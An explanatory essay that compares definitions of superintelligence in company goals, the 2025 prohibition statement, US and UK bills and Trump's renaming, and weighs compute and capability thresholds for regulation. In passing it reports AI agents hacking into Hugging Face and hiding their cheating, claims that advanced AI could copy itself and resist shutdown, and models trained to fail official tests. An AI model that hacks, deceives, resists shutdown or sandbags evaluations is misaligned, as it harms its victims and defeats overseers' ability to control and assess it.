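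*Undecidability* rules out some general methods, such as a test that shows for every program whether it will eventually stop. Greater speed or memory doesn't change this, but there are still many individual cases to settle. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the question for every five-state Turing machine, a standard simple model of a computer, when started with a blank memory. Mathematicians have proved that the usual axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can't settle it for every such machine with 745 states. The axioms may become insufficient at a much lower number of states, but people have probably not reached that limit.

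### What "greatly" can mean when there is little room

No system could greatly exceed people with computers at finding the shortest route through the world's towns or forecasting the weather ten days ahead. If enough domains were like these, no system could meet Bostrom's definition, however intelligent it was. Yudkowsky's rule that a system must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every domain solves part of the problem. But a forecasting system that fell an hour short of the theoretical limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted would still not be optimal, so the rule should also accept performance close to the best possible.

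A stronger human comparator increases the number of domains in which a machine cannot have a large lead. People without instruments or computers can hardly forecast the weather beyond a day or two, and nobody could plan a good route through a million towns by hand, so a machine has enormous room to outperform them in both tasks. Google DeepMind's standard compares machines with human experts who have the technology of 2010, including supercomputers, which leaves much less room.

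One could instead measure how much of the available room a system has used. If people can usefully forecast the weather for 10 days and the limit is 14, a system that manages 13 has closed three-quarters of the gap. That would be an excellent forecasting system, but a system that removed three-quarters of a 0.1% inefficiency in a delivery route would score the same. Someone would still have to decide which improvements matter. The method also requires knowing the limit of possible performance, which is unknown even for chess.

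Making each decision slightly better can produce a very large lead in a contest. Some of the people in Jerusalem began their chess games with an extra rook, played with more than 90% accuracy and still lost. A company that was slightly better than its rivals at pricing, hiring and design might likewise win most of their customers. Bostrom's phrase "cognitive performance" could refer to the quality of decisions or to their results, and a system might far exceed people in results but not in decision quality.

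Nobody knows how good performance could get in scientific discovery, invention or persuasion, so an AI system that is slightly better than people could be near the limit or far below it. A large lead over people proves that human ability was well below the limit. Chess programs showed this without anyone having worked out perfect play, and AI has begun to show it in mathematical proof.

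## Superintelligence as a goal and as a legal category

Several companies have made superintelligence their goal, and legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced bills to ban it, although nobody knows how far AI can surpass people in most domains. Few of these companies and bills use Bostrom's definition. The companies tend to describe what a superintelligence would do for its users, while the bills describe how it would compare with people or what harm it could do.

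### What the companies are aiming for

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the company was "before anything else" a "superintelligence research company". A 2023 post by OpenAI's leaders describes superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI", and the company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's goal is therefore a system far more capable than one that already does most paid work better than people. This definition of AGI is economic, and a system could meet it while being mediocre at science, because research is a small share of paid work.

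Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced the goal of "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He meant very advanced AI that always serves people, and he preferred systems built for particular problems to a single unlimited one. Microsoft had already described a diagnostic system as a step towards "medical superintelligence". On 304 difficult published cases, it was right up to 85.5% of the time, compared with 20% for experienced doctors working without colleagues or reference books. Under Suleyman's definition, Microsoft could achieve superintelligence in one field at a time. Bostrom would accept the phrase "medical superintelligence" only because the adjective makes the restriction explicit.

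In a July 2025 essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that "helps you achieve your goals". He didn't specify how much better than people such a system must be at anything, so Meta could count a popular assistant as a success and no test of its abilities could prove otherwise. Safe Superintelligence, which the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that a safe superintelligence was its "one goal and one product" but didn't define the term. The Chinese company Alibaba also names superintelligence as a goal, according to *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

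All these goals are looser than Google DeepMind's standard of tens of thousands of experts working for a decade. None of them measures how fast a system learns, whereas Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would. Outsiders therefore have no clear way to tell whether a company has reached its goal.

### The 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories.

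The statement's preamble describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, but "all humans" makes it clearer whom the systems must outperform. Other opponents of superintelligence use a similarly high threshold. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, describes AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities", including military ones.

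A strict definition suits a warning, because the more capable a system is, the more plausible it is that people could not control it. It suits a prohibition less well, because a company could build a system that outperformed everyone at 80% of cognitive tasks without breaking the rule, and then break it by accident with the next model.

An open letter from March 2023 avoided this problem by calling for a pause of at least six months on training any system "more powerful than GPT-4". People disagreed about what "powerful" meant, but GPT-4 existed and anyone could test it. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both the letter and the 2025 statement in support of a moratorium on new AI data centres.

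### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced a broader bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that violated it could lose their right to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has not become law, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

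Sanders and Casar define superintelligence differently in two documents about their bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

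Under the summary's wording, an AI that equalled a typical adult at many things would be a superintelligence, so the ban would cover AGI and probably the leading chatbots too. Under the press release's wording, the AI must be ahead of humans in more than half of all domains. Neither wording requires a large lead or specifies which humans to compare the AI with. If the comparison is with a typical adult and there are 100 domains, a system slightly ahead in 51 of them meets the press release's definition. This is a much lower standard than the one in the 2025 statement.

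Both documents' definitions also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This part of the definition doesn't require comparing the AI with people, so it could cover a system that was poor at most things but extremely good at seizing power.

A British bill relies entirely on this second approach. ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Under the bill, such AI counts as "artificial superintelligence" even if it is no better than people at anything else. Bills introduced by individual members of parliament rarely become law.

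### The precursor traits and existing AI

The American bill also prohibits AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics. The first, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and ...". Another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and an AI's ability to modify its own functions.

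Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that these traits describe AI already in use. The sponsors themselves say in their press release that AI models can automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models because it bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the traits. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

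The objection is strong for hacking and deception. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders's announcement cited an attack in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. If "deceive humans" has its ordinary meaning, AI already had this trait in 2019, when a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, partly by bluffing.

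It is less clear whether current AI "greatly" accelerates AI research. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI's use in research caused most of the acceleration. If progress went from one unit a year to two and AI caused more than half of the increase, progress without AI would have been less than 1.5 units, so AI made progress between about 1.3 and 2 times as fast. A court could reasonably decide either way on "greatly", but Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

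The bill may be meant to cover existing systems. Casar said that it would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, and according to the press release, the new department would supervise their removal. But he also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. To exempt ordinary chatbots, legislators would need to specify how strong each trait must be.

Any AI that exceeded people in most domains would almost certainly be able to accelerate AI research or deceive someone, so the list of precursors would make it illegal before anyone had to decide whether it was a superintelligence. The term "superintelligence" is vague, and it matters more as a statement of what the law is meant to prevent.

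### "Super intelligence" as a name for all AI

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake and said the new name "sounds much better", according to The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers*.

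Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* points out that a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" could now be about ChatGPT, autonomous agents or a hypothetical system more intelligent than any human. Trump's use of the term also covers spam filters, so by that definition superintelligence has existed for decades.

The two meanings have already caused confusion. Trump told the assembly "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If he meant AI in general, he was promising to support an industry. Casar replied as if Trump meant the systems that Casar's bill would ban. The article suggests that Trump didn't know the word had a technical meaning.

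A statute that defines its own terms is fairly safe from this confusion, because courts apply its definitions. The renaming causes more confusion in documents that rely on the ordinary meaning, such as opinion polls, draft treaties and public statements. If a poll asked whether the government should prohibit super intelligence, some people would think of a machine that surpasses humanity and others of the assistant on their phone.

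### Three systems under nine definitions

Three hypothetical systems show how much the definitions differ. The *mathematician* is far better than anyone at mathematics, physics and programming, but worse than most adults at understanding pictures. The *generalist* is as good as a specialist in every field, and its owner runs a million copies that work together. The *weapons designer* can design new biological weapons better than any specialist and can do nothing else.

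| Definition | Mathematician | Million generalists | Weapons designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Yes, if it serves people | Unclear | No |
| Meta, 2025 | Probably not | Probably | No |
| The 2025 statement | No | Unclear | No |
| American bill, sponsors' summary | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| American bill, press release | Unclear | Depends on the comparator | Probably not |
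| American bill, precursor traits | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| British bill | Probably not | Probably | Unclear |
| Trump's renaming | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The generalist matches specialists without surpassing them, so it meets the definition in the summary of the American bill only because that definition includes the word "match". It meets the press release's definition if "human" means a typical adult, but not if the word means the best person in each field. Under the 2025 statement, the answer depends on whether a million cooperating copies count as one system.

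The mathematician's poor vision counts against it only if the definition covers vision. The system might satisfy "a broad range of domains", since mathematics, physics and programming include many tasks, but it is harder to argue that these fields make up "most domains". It would probably have a precursor trait in any case, because mathematics and programming are central to AI research. The British bill could cover the system if it were able to break the encryption that protects government communications.

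The weapons designer may be the most dangerous of the three in the hands of a terrorist, but no definition that requires broad ability covers it. The American bill's clause on disempowering humanity probably doesn't either, because the sponsors' summary requires AI that can "plan and execute" the disempowerment, and this system can only produce a design. The list of precursor traits includes help with biological weapons, so it does cover the system. A rule about the specific capability protects people from this kind of danger better than any definition of superintelligence does.

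### Critics of the word

Some critics argue that the term "superintelligence" mainly serves the people who use it, by making a company's product sound historic to investors and recruits and like an emergency to voters and legislators. Trump openly preferred the term, partly because he thought it sounded better.

A word can be meaningful even when people have a motive for using it. Drug companies profit from the word "cure", but patients can still find out whether a drug cures them. A speaker reveals more by changing a word's meaning while keeping its prestige, which the philosopher Charles Stevenson called a "persuasive definition" in 1938. Suleyman's phrase "humanist superintelligence" is arguably an example, because it makes service to people part of the goal's definition. A powerful system that harmed people would not qualify as a humanist superintelligence, but this doesn't make the system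 that Microsoft actually builds any safer.

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) raises a separate objection, that the benefits people expect from superintelligence do not follow from its definition. Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, not whether the system would want to help anyone, who would own it, or who would pay for its inventions. Even if a superintelligence designed a cheap cure for malaria, doctors would still have to test it, factories would have to make it, and someone would have to deliver it to villages without a clinic. Many people already die of diseases that existing medicines can treat.

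Supporters can reply that greater ability makes such benefits more likely, even if it doesn't guarantee them. This argument is reasonable for problems that lack a solution, such as Alzheimer's disease, but much weaker for problems that persist because people with power or money have no interest in solving them.

The same objection applies to claims about the dangers. Sobel told parliament that superintelligent AI would be able to copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. A system that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains would probably have the skill to do these things, but the definition doesn't imply that it would try to or that its owners would give it the opportunity. People who predict catastrophe and people who predict abundance both need separate evidence about how AI systems behave and how well people can contain them.

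### Vague terms with thresholds attached

A law can replace a vague concept with a number, as it does when it defines adulthood by age, or it can use both the concept and the number. Most countries limit drivers' blood alcohol, which police can check before a crash. Many also have a vaguer offence of being unfit to drive, which covers people who are below the limit but clearly drunk.

Without such a threshold, companies may not know what a law requires of them. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most advanced models report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that this duty depends on one definition, and that uncertainty about its scope may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026.

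The most common threshold for AI is the amount of computation used in training. A standard estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and an inspector can compare it with the number of chips and how long they run. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and this model would be well over that threshold.

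*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but it proposes limits on computation, so inspectors would never have to decide whether a system met that description.

Computation is a poor guide to ability, however, because training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A fixed limit would then allow increasingly capable systems. A single limit also fails for narrow systems, which may need far less computation. To allow for this, a 2023 US executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such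 as DNA.

Thresholds on specific capabilities measure the danger more directly, but they raise the same questions that Bostrom's definition left open. One example is a threshold on "uplift", the extent to which AI helps people to design a weapon. If 10 out of 100 novices can complete a step with a search engine and 15 can do it with an AI, the AI provides uplift. But the search engine also provides uplift compared with a library. A usable rule therefore has to specify who is tested, what tools they would otherwise have and how large an increase is too large.

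| Type of threshold | When inspectors can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Before training | Misses efficient and narrow systems |
| More capable than a named model | During and after training | Needs an agreed measure of capability |
| A specific dangerous capability | During and after training | A test may fail to reveal what the system can do |
| Power to subvert the authorities | Possibly only once the system has used it | May come too late |

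A limit on capability should be somewhat below the level that would cause harm, since a developer may discover a new ability only after creating it. Developers will also adapt to whatever the law specifies. The American ban on assault weapons from 1994 to 2004 listed particular models and features, such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers soon sold similar rifles without those features. An AI developer might likewise train a model to fail the official test while leaving the underlying ability intact. The sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar bill addresses this with a clause on AI that someone can "easily" modify, which counts abilities that an easy modification would reveal.

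A law can use a computation threshold to select AI systems, then have them evaluated for specific dangers. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 sets the threshold for federal evaluation at 10²⁶ operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* lists the dangers evaluators would look for as loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming, and adds that the Department of Energy would have to assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. Because the computation threshold only selects systems to examine, it can be crude as long as it is low enough, but 10²⁶ operations is probably too high to catch an AI system that designs weapons.
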